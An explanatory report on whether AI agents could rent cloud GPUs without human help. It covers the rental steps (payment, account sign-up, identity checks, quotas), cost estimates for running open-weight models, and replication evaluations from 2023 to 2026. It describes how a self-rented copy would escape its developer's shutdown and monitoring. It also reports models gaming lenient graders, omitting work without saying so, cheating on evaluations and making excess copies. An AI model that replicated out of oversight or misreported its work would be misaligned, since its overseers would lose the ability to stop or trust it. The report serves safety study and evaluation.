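# Whether AI agents can rent cloud compute on their own

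## What renting a GPU involves and why an AI agent might do it

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a chip that does many simple calculations at once, and most large AI models run on GPUs. Cloud providers keep data centres full of them and rent them out by the hour or the second. A customer with an account and a means of payment can start a machine from a web page or with a line of code, without appearing in person. An AI agent is a language model that uses tools such as a command line, a browser or a wallet to work towards a goal over many steps. It can also fill in a web page and write a line of code, so it might be able to rent GPUs with no person arranging it. It might pay in cryptocurrency or use someone else's credentials (passwords, keys or tokens that give access to an account).

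Whether AI agents can rent compute matters because it affects who can shut them down. A developer that runs a model in its own data centre can monitor the model and stop it by shutting down the machines. It can't do either to a copy running on hardware the model has rented elsewhere. The company that owns the rented hardware can end the rental at any moment, but the agent looks like any other paying customer, so the company has no reason to act until someone identifies the agent's account. By then, an agent with money left may have rented from another seller.

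*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey by academic and industry researchers, lists "unstoppable autonomous agents" among the dangers of joining AI agents to decentralised networks and cryptocurrency. An agent that only rents machines is better described as hard to find and quick to move than as unstoppable, since every rented machine has an owner who can shut it off. Getting compute, the processing capacity to run on, is one part of what safety researchers call autonomous replication, in which an AI system sets up and sustains working copies of itself without human help.

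An agent might rent a GPU without any wish to escape. If someone tells it to train a small model by morning and the machine it runs on is too slow, renting a faster one is the obvious next step. Its owner might also give it a wallet and tell it to keep itself running, as an experiment or in the hope of profit. Safety researchers worry about a third case, in which an agent seeks compute to keep running after its operators would have stopped it, perhaps only because staying on helps with its other goals. All these rentals look alike to the seller, which is a good reason to examine what agents can do separately from what they are inclined to do.

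### Running the weights or running the scaffold

An agent consists of a model and a scaffold. The model is a set of weights, the numbers that training produced, which take up many gigabytes or even terabytes. The scaffold is the program, prompts and memory files that turn the model into an agent, and it is usually small enough to email. The claim that an agent "copied itself to a server" can therefore mean that it copied the model or only the scaffold.

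An agent that copies only its scaffold does not need a GPU. It needs a small server, which costs a few dollars a month, and paid access to a model that runs on somebody else's machines. The copied program sends each question to the model over the internet and acts on the answer. Because the model stays where it was, whoever sells access to it can cut the agent off.

How much that cancellation disrupts an agent depends on the model it uses. *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* (2026), by Ornn, a firm that tracks compute prices, points out that closed models run only where their developers have authorised them to, so a developer can still cut off a scaffold that depends on its model. An open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run on suitable hardware, has many sellers. The paper cites snapshots from September 2026 in which eighteen to twenty-two providers served each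 of several popular open models. An agent that lost its key with one provider would have to open an account with another.

To run its own weights, an agent needs GPUs with enough combined memory to hold every parameter. It also needs a copy of the weights, which it can download if its model is open-weight. If the model is closed, the agent would first have to steal the weights from its developer's systems, which is a separate problem from renting. It could instead rent GPUs and run an open-weight model on them, but that would be a different model with, at most, the first one's notes.

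Only an agent that runs model weights on rented hardware depends on neither the developer's data centre nor a seller of model access. This arrangement, which the steps below describe, is also much more expensive.

### The steps of a rental

An agent first needs money to rent a GPU, though the initial amount can be small. Massed Compute's *Rent NVIDIA Cloud GPUs On Demand* advertises machines from $0.43 an hour with a one-hour minimum. An agent has no money unless someone has given it some or it has earned or taken some.

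The buyer also needs a form of payment the seller accepts, which for most sellers means a payment card. Card issuers must know who their customers are, so every card is tied to a person or a company, and either the issuer or the seller's fraud filter can refuse the charge. Cryptocurrency payments don't go through a bank, and Allen and colleagues list "the ability to create accounts and transfer funds without registration or identification" among cryptocurrency's characteristic features. Whoever holds the key to a self-custodial wallet, one with no bank or exchange in between, can spend from it, and a program can hold a key. But many sellers don't take cryptocurrency.

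The renter then needs an account. The sign-up form typically asks for an e-mail address and consent to the terms of service, and often for a code sent to a phone. It may also include a puzzle meant to tell people from programs. These checks can stop an agent that has no phone number or fails the puzzle. The terms of service are also an obstacle because they are a contract, and software cannot be a party to a contract. A provider that finds no person or organization responsible for an account has grounds to close it.

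The provider may also run a know-your-customer (KYC) check to establish who the customer is, for example from an identity document and a photograph. Some providers do this at sign-up, some only after a large order or a suspicious payment, and some not at all where the law doesn't require it. In 2024 the US government proposed making cloud providers verify their foreign customers. Of all the steps, this one is most clearly designed for humans. An agent has no passport, so any it presented would be forged or someone else's.

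A customer with a working cloud account may still be unable to rent a GPU. Large clouds set quotas, which limit how much of each resource an account can use, and the GPU quota for new accounts is often low or zero. To raise it, the customer has to submit a request explaining what the GPUs are for. The provider can refuse, or wait until the account has a record of paid bills. Quotas exist to limit fraud and ration scarce chips, but they also slow down AI agents, as they would any new customer.

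Then the customer picks an instance, which is a virtual machine that the provider bills by the hour or second, and starts it. The obstacle at this step is availability. In the spring of 2026, SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* compared renting a cluster to "trying to buy drugs". On 1 September, by Ornn's count, customers were renting 90% of the listed capacity of the A100, a GPU that came out in 2020. By late November, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden oversupply. Availability and prices can also change within hours. While the GPU seller Spheron was writing *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud* (2026), a guide to running the open-weight model Kimi K3, the price of one common GPU doubled in an afternoon and offers for three types vanished from Spheron's listings.

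Installing a model once required a specialist, but DigitalOcean now offers one-click installation of small models on rented machines with one or eight GPUs. Large models take more care, though the instructions are public and consist mostly of commands to type, which suits a language model. Spheron allows about 50 minutes to set up Kimi K3 on four machines with eight GPUs each, most of it spent downloading. The mistakes are mundane, such as using a main disk that is too small for the files, or including one machine that differs from the other three, which stops the whole group from starting.

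After that the customer has to keep paying. When a prepaid balance runs out or a card fails, the provider stops the machine and eventually deletes the data. Providers also rent "spot" capacity at a discount, on condition that they can take it back without notice even when the bill is paid. This is a serious weakness for a model spread over many GPUs, because each GPU holds a different part of the model and losing one stops the whole model from running. An agent trying to keep itself running long-term would need a spare copy somewhere else and, unless it started with a lot of money, an income.

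### Four types of seller

How hard these steps are depends on the type of provider, and practice varies within each type. Providers also disclose much more about their prices than about their rules for flagging suspicious accounts, because fraudsters could use the rules to avoid detection.

Hyperscale clouds, such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud, are the largest general providers. They ask a new customer for contact details, a telephone number and a payment card, and they generally bill after use. This means giving credit to strangers, so they have good reason to start new customers on a small quota. These clouds also charge the most. IntuitionLabs compared list prices in 2026 and found that a machine with eight H100s (Nvidia's standard data-centre GPU of the previous generation) cost $55.04 an hour at AWS, $88.49 at Google and $98.32 at Microsoft, or roughly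 $7 to $12 per GPU.

Specialist GPU clouds rent out little besides GPUs. In the same comparison, two of them charged $3.29 and $3.99 an hour for a single H100. They commonly require an e-mail address and either a card or prepaid credit, and prepayment reduces what they can lose on a bad customer. They compete on speed. Massed Compute promises a machine in about 90 seconds with no contract, and it sells a programmatic interface to customers who want to automate their renting. An agent could use that interface instead of working through a web page. Large or unusual orders take longer, and somebody at the seller usually reviews the large ones. Massed Compute quotes one to three days for a whole physical server. A customer who wants part of one of Nvidia's 72-GPU racks from Spheron has to submit the number of GPUs, the dates and the intended workload, and wait for an answer.

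A compute marketplace owns few or no GPUs. It matches customers with many separate hosts, which may be data centres or people with a spare machine. Vast.ai's *Rent GPUs* shows one set of pages for customers and another for hosts. Customers open an account with the marketplace and usually load it with credit. In a marketplace listing, "verified" describes the machine and doesn't affect who may rent it.

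Some marketplaces run through a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single company controls. The customer pays in cryptocurrency, and a wallet largely takes the place of an account. On Akash, one such network, providers set prices through live bids, according to Narahari's *B300 Rental Cost in 2026*, an article on the network's own site. If no provider has a bid open for the hardware the customer wants, the customer has to request access and wait. So even if the form of payment suits an AI agent well, the machine it needs may be unavailable. Allen and colleagues, who are industry insiders, judge that mainstream AI developers have not yet adopted decentralised infrastructure to any real extent, and that its sellers have yet to provide a rigorous comparison of its costs with those of centralised clouds.

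### What it costs

The basic sum is short. A month of 30 days has 720 hours, so

monthly cost = number of GPUs × hourly price per GPU × 720.

Renting eight GPUs at $3 an hour each for a 30-day month (720 hours) costs 8 × $3 × 720 = $17,280. After looking up the price, a renter still has to work out how many GPUs the model needs. That depends mainly on memory, because the GPUs together must hold all of the model's weights, with room left for the text the model is working on.

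Qwen3-32B, a small open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, has about 32 billion parameters. At the usual two bytes each, they take up 64 gigabytes, so they fit on one H100 GPU, which has 80 gigabytes of memory. In mid-October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026), an H100 cost $2.74 an hour in an index of completed rentals, while the median advertised price was $3.53. Running the model around the clock for 30 days would cost $1,973 at the first price or $2,542 at the second.

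Renting can cost far less if someone compresses the parameters to half a byte each, at some loss of quality. The parameters then fill 16 gigabytes and fit on a 24-gigabyte card of the kind found in workstations. On 3 December 2026, Unit Price Index's *Cloud GPU Rental* tracker listed such cards from $0.16 an hour, or $115 a month, and 48-gigabyte cards from $0.33 an hour, or $238 a month.

How much such a model could do for an agent is less clear than the price. GMI Cloud claims that Qwen3-32B on one H100 covers most of the coding, reasoning and multilingual tasks for which companies deploy a far larger model. The claim deserves some skepticism because GMI Cloud rents out GPUs. Even if it is true, it concerns tasks that a company has set up and supervises, which are different from finding and keeping one's own hardware.

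A leading open-weight model takes up much more space. The Chinese company Moonshot AI put the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on the model-sharing site Hugging Face in November 2026 for anyone to deploy on their own, as TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page lists 2.8 trillion parameters, which would take up 1.4 terabytes at half a byte each. The actual download, like that of its predecessor Kimi K3, is 1.56 terabytes because some parts of the model are stored at higher precision.

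The difference determines which machine can run the model. Eight of Nvidia's B200 GPUs have 1,536 gigabytes of memory between them, which is enough for the estimated size but about 25 gigabytes short of the actual size. A customer who trusted the estimate would pay for most of a long loading process before it failed. Eight of the newer B300s have 2,304 gigabytes and can run the model in a single machine, as Spheron did with K3.1 Pro. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from the makers of vLLM, a widely used program for running models, likewise recommends eight B300s for K3 and says that customers on the B200 generation need at least sixteen GPUs.

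B300 rental prices vary widely. On 12 November 2026, Spheron offered eight at spot rates for $53.92 an hour, or $6.74 per GPU. On-demand list prices collected by Thunder Compute in October ranged from $7.10 per GPU at the cheapest specialist to $17.80 at AWS. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives a market estimate of $10.85 for late November.

| Model | Hardware | Price per GPU-hour | Cost per month | Source of price |
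|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, compressed | one 24 GB card | $0.16 | $115 | Unit Price Index |
| Qwen3-32B | one H100 | $2.74 | $1,973 | EconoTimes |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | eight B300s, spot | $6.74 | $38,822 | Spheron |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | eight B300s, cheapest on-demand | $7.10 | $40,896 | Thunder Compute |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | eight B300s, market estimate | $10.85 | $62,496 | EconoTimes |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | eight B300s at AWS | $17.80 | $102,528 | Thunder Compute |

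Thirty-two H100s, an older GPU, can also hold a model of this size, but they cost more than the eight B300s. At Spheron's spot price of $70.40 an hour for all 32, they come to $50,688 a month. They are also very slow. One such group ran Kimi K3 at 5.8 tokens a second for a single user (a token is a word or part of one).

An agent needs roughly $40,000 to $100,000 a month to run on one of the best open models. Once the machine is rented for one copy, the next few dozen add almost nothing to the bill, because it can answer many requests at once. Spheron measured K3.1 Pro on eight B300s at 2,073 tokens a second across 64 simultaneous requests, or about 32 tokens a second for each. The cheapest monthly bill split 64 ways is around $607 per stream. Agents that keep very long records in memory would cost more each, because fewer than 64 would fit on a machine.

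The same measurement gives a rough idea of what an agent would pay if it copied only its scaffold. Spheron's cost was $6.65 per million tokens written. If a seller of model access charged the same, an agent that wrote a million tokens a day would owe about $200 a month, which is about 0.5% of the cheapest bill for the eight B300s. The agent would also pay a few dollars for its server and a charge for the text it reads.

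## The first tests: setting up models on cloud servers, 2023 and 2024

In 2023 and 2024, researchers first tested whether AI agents could set up models on cloud servers. These results are out of date because the models are several generations old, and newer ones did far better in later replication tests by the UK AI Security Institute. The early tests still matter because they show which steps of renting cloud compute researchers measured and which they skipped, and because AI companies later wrote the ability being tested into their safety policies.

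### The ARC Evals study

METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, ran the first of these studies under its earlier name, ARC Evals. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) defined "autonomous replication and adaptation" as four abilities. An AI system must be able to make money, use money or other resources to get more computing power, install and improve its own weights and scaffold on new systems, and notice when a plan is failing and try another. The definition left out stealing the weights so that it would still be useful if someone leaked or stole a model.

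Three of the four agents ran on versions of OpenAI's GPT-4, one of them a pre-release version, and the fourth ran on Anthropic's Claude 1.3. The scaffold, the software around the model, gave the model its task and described the actions it could take. At each step, the model wrote down some reasoning and chose an action. The scaffold then carried out the action on a virtual machine and added the result to the text the model read before choosing again. The simplest agent, GPT-4-simple, could only run commands. The others could also browse the web and hand parts of the task to new copies of the model.

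Each agent tried each of twelve tasks once, for 48 runs in total. A human overseer approved every step in the browser and intervened when an action would have affected a stranger, for instance by playing the target of a phishing e-mail. The overseer also overrode refusals. If the model wrote that it could not complete a task, the overseer might replace that sentence with "I will make a plan to accomplish this task" and let it continue. The prompts gave the agents the goal of gaining control of resources. The study therefore measured only what the agents could do and gives no evidence of what they would have done if left alone.

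Overseers otherwise gave almost no help. When a run ended, a person used written criteria to mark it complete, partially complete or not complete. Partial credit could be easy to get. On a task that asked for the BBC's ten most-read articles, any correct title from the BBC News homepage was enough.

Nine of the 48 runs succeeded. All four agents found a password in a file system, two made a phone call through an account the testers had supplied, two looked up an election result on Wikipedia, and one listed the BBC articles. No agent completed any of the other eight tasks, which included setting up a Bitcoin wallet, something an agent paying in cryptocurrency would need. One agent created a wallet but got stuck trying to work out how to access its credentials.

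### GPT-J on an Amazon server

In two of the failed tasks, the agent started with an AWS account. One task was to install GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, on a virtual machine rented through Amazon's EC2 service and confirm that the model could generate text. The testers had already opened the account, installed Amazon's command-line tool and configured it with access keys. The agent still had to choose a large enough machine, set the network rules so that it could log in, create a login key, start the machine, and install and run the model.

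GPT-4-simple completed several of these steps. It looked for running machines, found none, chose a machine type with a GPU and opened the port for remote login. When its login failed because too many users had permission to read the key file, it restricted the permissions and tried again.

None of the four agents got GPT-J running. The best attempt earned partial credit for starting a large server and copying a relevant code repository onto it. Another agent never saved its login key to a file, and a third delegated the work badly. The fourth failed because it didn't consider a smaller server. This suggests Amazon had refused it a larger one, perhaps because of a quota, but Kinniment and colleagues don't say so.

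The other AWS task was harder. The agent had to download LLaMA-7B, an open model from Meta, and train it further to handle longer texts. All four agents failed again, and at least two had trouble before they had a working server. One wrongly concluded that it could not create a new login key, and another kept repeating commands that failed to start a machine. The third got stuck in a loop while browsing, and the fourth gave up after some setbacks.

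Most of the failures were ordinary system administration errors. The agents misread error messages and repeated commands that had just failed. When they delegated work to another copy of the model, they often left out the account credentials, apparently without taking into account that the copy couldn't otherwise see them.

### What the supplied credentials left untested

In the phishing task, one of the GPT-4 agents had to sign up for a hosting service itself so that it could put up a fake login page to target a volunteer. It had a working e-mail account for the task, but it tried to sign up with two hosting companies as "aiassistant@example.com" and failed at both. A security check deterred it at the first company, and it kept clicking the wrong element on the second company's site. In a different run, the overseer ended a browsing session that had reached a CAPTCHA puzzle.

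Kinniment and colleagues report that their agents often failed to create accounts, even with e-mail providers, so the researchers supplied the credentials for most tasks. This was sensible, because if every task had started with a sign-up form, most runs would have ended there without testing the later steps. Scores on all the tasks might then have jumped together once a model could sign up.

The AWS tasks began after most of the steps in renting a server were done. Someone else had found the money, entered the payment details and passed whatever checks Amazon made, and someone else would get the bill. An agent that completed the GPT-J task would have shown that it could run a cloud account it already had. Apart from the failed sign-ups, the study provides little evidence about whether the agent could have obtained the account itself.

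The failures are better evidence than successes would have been, because the researchers chose tasks they thought were easier than replicating in the real world. An agent that failed most of them was very unlikely to be able to replicate. The researchers concluded that their four agents were far from capable of it, but they did not extend this conclusion to future agents or to better agents built on the same models. The released version of GPT-4 had already completed a few more tasks than the pre-release version, after extra training that was not aimed at replication.

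An independent programmer soon tried to reproduce the results with a new GPT-4 agent, similar to GPT-4-simple but with a web browser. The programmer ran it on a laptop and reviewed each command before it executed. It completed every task that any of the original four agents had completed. It also created a Bitcoin wallet and partly succeeded at counting the dogs in an image, which the original agents had failed to do. The programmer had spent two or three hours improving the prompt while working through the tasks, so some of the gain may have come from tuning the agent to the test.

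The reproduction did no better on cloud servers. The programmer gave the agent access to an AWS account, but the agent did not earn even partial credit for setting up GPT-J. The agent had no e-mail address or debit card, so the reproduction tested even less of the sign-up process than the original study. The programmer left out the last three tasks, including the one with LLaMA-7B, because he or she expected the agent to fail them.

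### OpenAI's tests in 2024

OpenAI ran similar tests on its own models and published the results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany its releases. For the *GPT-4o System Card*, from August 2024, it gave GPT-4o access to an account on Microsoft's Azure cloud. In one task, GPT-4o had to load an open language model and make it answer requests over the internet. In another, it had to build a server that would pass requests on to OpenAI's own models and check who was sending them, which OpenAI counted as simple software engineering in service of fraud.

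GPT-4o scored 0% over 100 trials. In most, it completed individual steps, such as creating login keys or logging in to a virtual machine, but lost a lot of time to simple mistakes. A few attempts passed the automatic grader but failed human review. In one of these, GPT-4o had started a web server that accepted correctly formatted requests but wasn't connected to a language model. METR also tested GPT-4o on 86 broader tasks in software, machine learning, cybersecurity and computer use, and found no significant improvement over GPT-4.

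By December the tests included renting a server. OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024) describes a task called "Buy GPU", in which the model used a browser to register with a cloud provider and start a virtual machine with an A100. In a second task, it had to install Mistral 7B, a small open model, on a machine that OpenAI had provided. The hardest task was again to build a server that passed requests on to a language model, this time using the Bitcoin network to authenticate them.

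No model passed any of the three tasks, although they did well on simplified parts of them. As with GPT-4o, the automatic grader was too lenient. It sometimes passed o1 and its smaller versions on the Mistral and Bitcoin tasks, but staff who read those attempts found that the models had left out major parts without reporting it. Several times, a model had installed something easier than Mistral 7B. OpenAI does not explain where the attempts to buy a GPU ended. They could have failed at the sign-up form, the payment or the quota, or because the model clicked the wrong button. Each would imply something different about how close o1 was to renting a machine.

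Buy GPU was the only one of these cloud tasks in which the agent had to open the account itself:

| Task | Cloud account | Starting a server | Installing the model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set up GPT-J (2023) | supplied | left to agent | left to agent | 0 of 4 agents, 1 partial |
| Retrain LLaMA-7B (2023) | supplied | left to agent | left to agent | 0 of 4 agents |
| Load an open model on Azure (GPT-4o, 2024) | supplied | left to agent | left to agent | 0% |
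| Load Mistral 7B (o1, 2024) | not needed | supplied | left to agent | no model passed |
| Buy GPU (o1, 2024) | left to agent | left to agent | not included | no model passed |

### Replication as a threshold in safety frameworks

During these tests, AI companies were writing safety frameworks, which name abilities that would make a model dangerous and commit the company to test for them and to add protections when a model gets close to having them. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul to evaluate their models for severe risks. Three of them, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had already published detailed policies.

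Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind included "self-proliferation" in their 2024 tests for dangerous capabilities. The company's *Frontier Safety Framework* followed in May 2024 and set a threshold called "Autonomy level 1". A model would reach it if it could acquire resources on its own and use them to "run and sustain additional copies of itself on hardware it rents". The company reasoned that such a model could expand harmful activity without running short of resources, and that the activity might be especially hard to contain if capable criminals supported it.

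This is a much higher bar than any of the tests above. The model has to get the resources itself, and the copies have to keep running, so starting one server with somebody else's account would fall well short. The bar is also oddly narrow, because its literal wording excludes a model that runs its copies only on machines it has broken into, although such a model might well have reached the framework's separate threshold for cyberattacks.

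Google DeepMind planned to test its models often enough to get a warning before they reached a threshold. If a model set off the warning, the company would draw up a response, which could include tighter security for the weights and limits on how people could use the model. If those protections weren't ready, it could pause development or release.

OpenAI instead rated each model's autonomy as low, medium, high or critical. Under its rules, it could release only models that scored medium or below once safeguards were in place. GPT-4o and o1 scored low. So did Operator, an agent that used a web browser, according to OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025). In early 2025, o3-mini became the first model in this series to score medium, according to OpenAI's *o3-mini System Card*.

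Both companies soon dropped these measures from their main lists. In February 2025, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) removed the autonomy threshold. A footnote explained that a new section on models that deliberately undermine human control now covered most of the advanced risk. The company also judged that the risk of people misusing a model with this ability called for no extra deployment safeguards and only fairly modest security for the weights. OpenAI revised its framework a few months later. OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card*, the first under the new version, lists three tracked categories: biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

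The threshold had not returned by April 2026. The nearest equivalent in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) covers "stealth and situational awareness". A model reaches this level if it understands its own circumstances and can evade basic oversight well enough that the company can't rule out the model significantly undermining human control.

There is a reasonable case for the change, because renting a server is a routine skill that customers will want in a software agent, and it becomes much more worrying in a model that can also evade the people supervising it. But a model could be very good at renting GPUs and bad at hiding, and if someone had leaked its weights, there might be no overseer for it to hide from. A threshold based on stealth doesn't measure how well a model would cope in that situation, which is the one Kinniment and colleagues had in mind when they left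 theft of the weights out of their definition.

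## The UK AI Security Institute's replication tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government organisation set up in 2023, was still testing for replication while AI companies were dropping it from their main lists of dangers. Its benchmark, RepliBench, has 20 tasks that test skills an AI agent would need to replicate itself across the internet. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), these skills include buying compute from a cloud provider and passing the know-your-customer checks required for financial services. RepliBench therefore covers more of the rental process than most of the tests from 2023 and 2024, in which people had usually opened the accounts beforehand.

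The tasks cover four stages of replication: obtaining a model's weights, obtaining compute and the money to pay for it, copying the agent onto that compute, and keeping access. Renting a GPU belongs to the second stage, so an agent could rent cloud compute and still fail to replicate.

Each model attempts each task ten times, and its overall score is its average success rate across tasks. AISI published a trend for 11 of the 20 tasks. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models had passed 60%. AISI doesn't name the models, and the text of its report doesn't explain why it chose those 11 tasks.

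Eleven tasks is a small sample. If a model always passed some of them and always failed the rest, an average of 60% would have a standard error of about 15 percentage points. An error that size makes a ranking of the top models unreliable, but it is far too small to explain a rise from under 5% to over 60%.

Training aimed at replication probably explains little of the rise. In late 2023 the best models almost never completed software tasks that take a human expert an hour or more, but by mid-2025 they completed over 40% of the ones AISI gave them. Much of replication is ordinary software work, such as starting servers and moving files, so getting better at that work will also make a model better at replicating.

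In AISI's results for the third quarter of 2025, the five best models did better at obtaining compute and money than at copying themselves onto the compute and keeping access to it. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* blurred this distinction by reporting that models struggled with "accessing a new computing resource", which sounds like trouble with renting. *SOCK* (2025), another replication benchmark, tested a range of open-weight and closed models and found that poor retention of context was among the main obstacles to persistent replication. This may explain the gap in AISI's results, since an agent that loses track of what it has set up will have trouble maintaining it.

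In December 2025, AISI judged that models were unlikely to replicate successfully in real-world conditions, and it had no evidence of any trying to do so spontaneously. AISI noted in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* that even a perfect score on its replication tests would not settle whether models could succeed in the real world or would try to spontaneously. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) put more than 20 agents under realistic operating pressures and measured how often, and by how much, they made more copies than they should have. It similarly concluded that an agent's success rate at replicating is a poor guide to the actual risk.

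### How a high average can hide a failed identity check

The results seem to conflict on renting compute. AISI found that models were strong at obtaining compute and money. Allen and colleagues, in their survey of AI and cryptocurrency, report that models could start cloud instances but fell short of full replication, "struggling in particular with identity verification". Identity checks are part of obtaining resources, so it is odd that models would struggle with them yet do well at obtaining resources overall.

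The dates may explain some of the conflict. The survey came out in August 2026 but cites the original RepliBench study from spring 2025. AISI's results by stage are from a few months after that study, and models may have improved at identity checks in between.

Both findings can also be true of the same model, because a stage's score is an average over several tasks. Suppose that an agent has a 90% chance of obtaining money, a 10% chance of passing an identity check, and a 90% chance of renting a GPU once it has an account. These numbers are invented. Their average is 63%, which looks good. If the agent has to do all three in a row, and success at one step doesn't affect the others, its chance is

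0.9 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.081, or about 8%.

If the agent has a 50% chance of copying the model and a 40% chance of keeping the copy running in the later stages, obtaining resources still has the highest average score of any stage, but it is the stage the agent is least likely to get through.

| Step | One attempt | Up to three independent attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Obtain money | 90% | 99.9% |
| Pass an identity check | 10% | 27.1% |
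| Rent a GPU | 90% | 99.9% |
| Copy the model onto it | 50% | 87.5% |
| Keep the copy running | 40% | 78.4% |
| Average of the five steps | 56% | 78.6% |
| All five in a row | 1.6% | 18.6% |

The agent averages a 56% success rate across the five steps and completes the whole chain 1.6% of the time. If the steps were independent and each had a 56% chance of success, it would complete the chain 5.5% of the time. Any uneven set of success rates with the same average would give a lower completion rate. For example, an agent that never passes the identity check never completes the chain, however well it does on the other steps.

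The identity check matters only if the agent has to pass one. AISI describes its task as a check for access to financial services, which an agent might need to open an account with a bank or a cryptocurrency exchange. If someone has already given the agent money and a cloud account, it can skip the first two steps. Its chance of completing the other three is 18% (0.9 × 0.5 × 0.4), compared with 1.6% for all five steps. A low score on identity checks is therefore much more informative about an agent starting from nothing than about one that a person has equipped.

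### Dependent steps and repeated attempts

Real steps aren't independent, so multiplying their probabilities gives the wrong answer. An agent that reads error messages carefully will do better at every step, so its successes will tend to come in the same runs. This raises the chance of completing the chain above the product of the probabilities, but never above the chance of completing the weakest step, which is 10% in the example.

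Earlier steps can also make later ones harder. When a benchmark has separate tasks, testers can start each one from a clean state. In a real chain, an agent starts each step with whatever the last one left, such as a half-empty wallet, a badly chosen server or an account that the seller has begun to distrust. A model could therefore pass every task separately and still fail the whole chain.

Retries raise the agent's chance of success. If each attempt at a step succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Allowing three attempts at every step in the example raises the chance of completing the chain from 1.6% to almost 19%. Running many agents has a similar effect, and many of the dangers that worry safety researchers require only one agent to succeed. If 100 agents each had an independent 1.6% chance, the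 chance of at least one succeeding would be about 80%.

Repeated attempts are rarely so independent. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* gives results for a set of 40 hacking challenges, of which Meta's model Muse Spark 1.0 solved 65.4% on a single attempt and 79.0% when it had ten. If every attempt at every challenge had had an independent 65.4% chance of success, ten attempts would have solved practically all of them. But the failures were concentrated in the hard challenges, where the model solved only 27.5% on a single attempt, compared with 97.7% of the easy ones. Extra attempts helped much less on challenges that were beyond the model's ability.

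An agent that fails an identity check because it clicked the wrong button may well succeed the next time, but an agent that has no identity document will be refused every time, and each refusal may make the seller more suspicious. Running a hundred copies of an agent without a document would therefore work little better than running one.

### Chains of tasks in the tests of 2026

In two sets of results from 2026, models completed some steps of a task but not the whole task, though neither set involved renting anything. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) tested agents on a Kubernetes cluster, a group of machines that share work under the same management software. The agents had to keep a service available under a persistent threat of termination. Mistral Small 3.1 copied itself in every run and Qwen2.5-72B did so in 80% of runs, but neither ever managed the escape needed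 to complete the task. Both are small or mid-sized open-weight models that were about a year old or older when the results came out, so they are a poor guide to what the best agents could do in 2026.

Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* describes hacking tests by Irregular, an AI security company. Muse Spark solved 19 of 27 challenges (70%) that each tested a single skill, under a generous rule that counted a challenge as solved if the model succeeded once in 20 runs. It completed none of the ten scenarios that required it to link such skills together across several machines. In some of them it got into the first machine, but it consistently failed to move on to others.

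Agents that cannot yet complete every step of replication may soon be able to. In its December 2025 report, AISI wrote that leading models still struggled with realistic multi-stage hacking exercises. By the following spring, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of its multi-step attack simulations from start to finish. Simulating an attack is different from renting compute, but both require an agent to follow a long plan through, as do the later stages of RepliBench, where models did poorly. The RepliBench scores of summer 2025 come from models now more than a year old, and the best agents of late 2026 would almost certainly do better.

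Anthropic's 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview lists "self-exfiltration and autonomous operation" among the pathways to harm, while Meta's 2026 risk report concentrates on whether a model could undermine the safety tests before its release or the automated monitoring after it. A Palisade Research study published in May 2026, and covered in The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*, found that agents had become much better at replicating, but they did it by breaking into computers rather than renting them.

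### Whether the tests are easier than real renting

AISI calls the RepliBench tasks simplified versions of the real actions, and a real seller would probably be harder to deal with. Real sellers can adjust their fraud filters whenever criminals get past them, while a simulated seller has only the defences that the testers thought to build. Separate tasks also can't measure very well whether an agent can keep avoiding suspicion, which it would need to do because a real provider can close an account days after opening it.

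Models may also score higher than they should by cheating. In July 2026, AISI reported finding cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking ability. An agent could, for example, get credit for a purchase by exploiting a flaw in a simulated shop, without showing that it can buy from a real one. In 2024, OpenAI's staff found something similar when they read attempts that an automatic grader had passed.

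The real market is easier than the test in one respect. An agent that fails a simulated check fails the task, but outside the test it could try another seller. Sellers vary widely in what they require of new customers, so an agent is more likely to find some seller that will accept its order than to get past a particular one. It could also find a person to help it.

The tests may understate the agents' abilities too. AISI often can't train the models further, doesn't let them use as much compute as they could, and doesn't always build a scaffold to suit the task. In its hacking tests, two weeks of concentrated work on an agent's scaffold (its tools, prompts and structure) raised one model's score by nearly 10 percentage points. The improved agent also reached a 25% success rate with about 13% as many tokens as the ordinary one.

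Token budgets matter at least as much. On the 40 hacking challenges, Meta found that Muse Spark 1.1 solved about 35% with a limit of 10,000 tokens per attempt and 92.9% with a far larger one. The older Muse Spark 1.0 did slightly better than its successor on the smallest budget and much worse on a large one, so a test with a tight limit would have wrongly ranked the older model higher. Someone who wanted an agent to rent a GPU would have little reason to stop it after 10,000 tokens. In mid-2026 AISI reported that raising the usual caps on its tests changed how difficult a task agents could solve and how fast the best models seemed to be improving.

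Agents outside the tests may also have better tools. AISI examined more than 1,000 public connectors that let AI systems use financial services, and found that those published between December 2024 and July 2025 increasingly let the system carry out transactions rather than only read data. An agent with a payment connector doesn't need to navigate a payment page designed for people.

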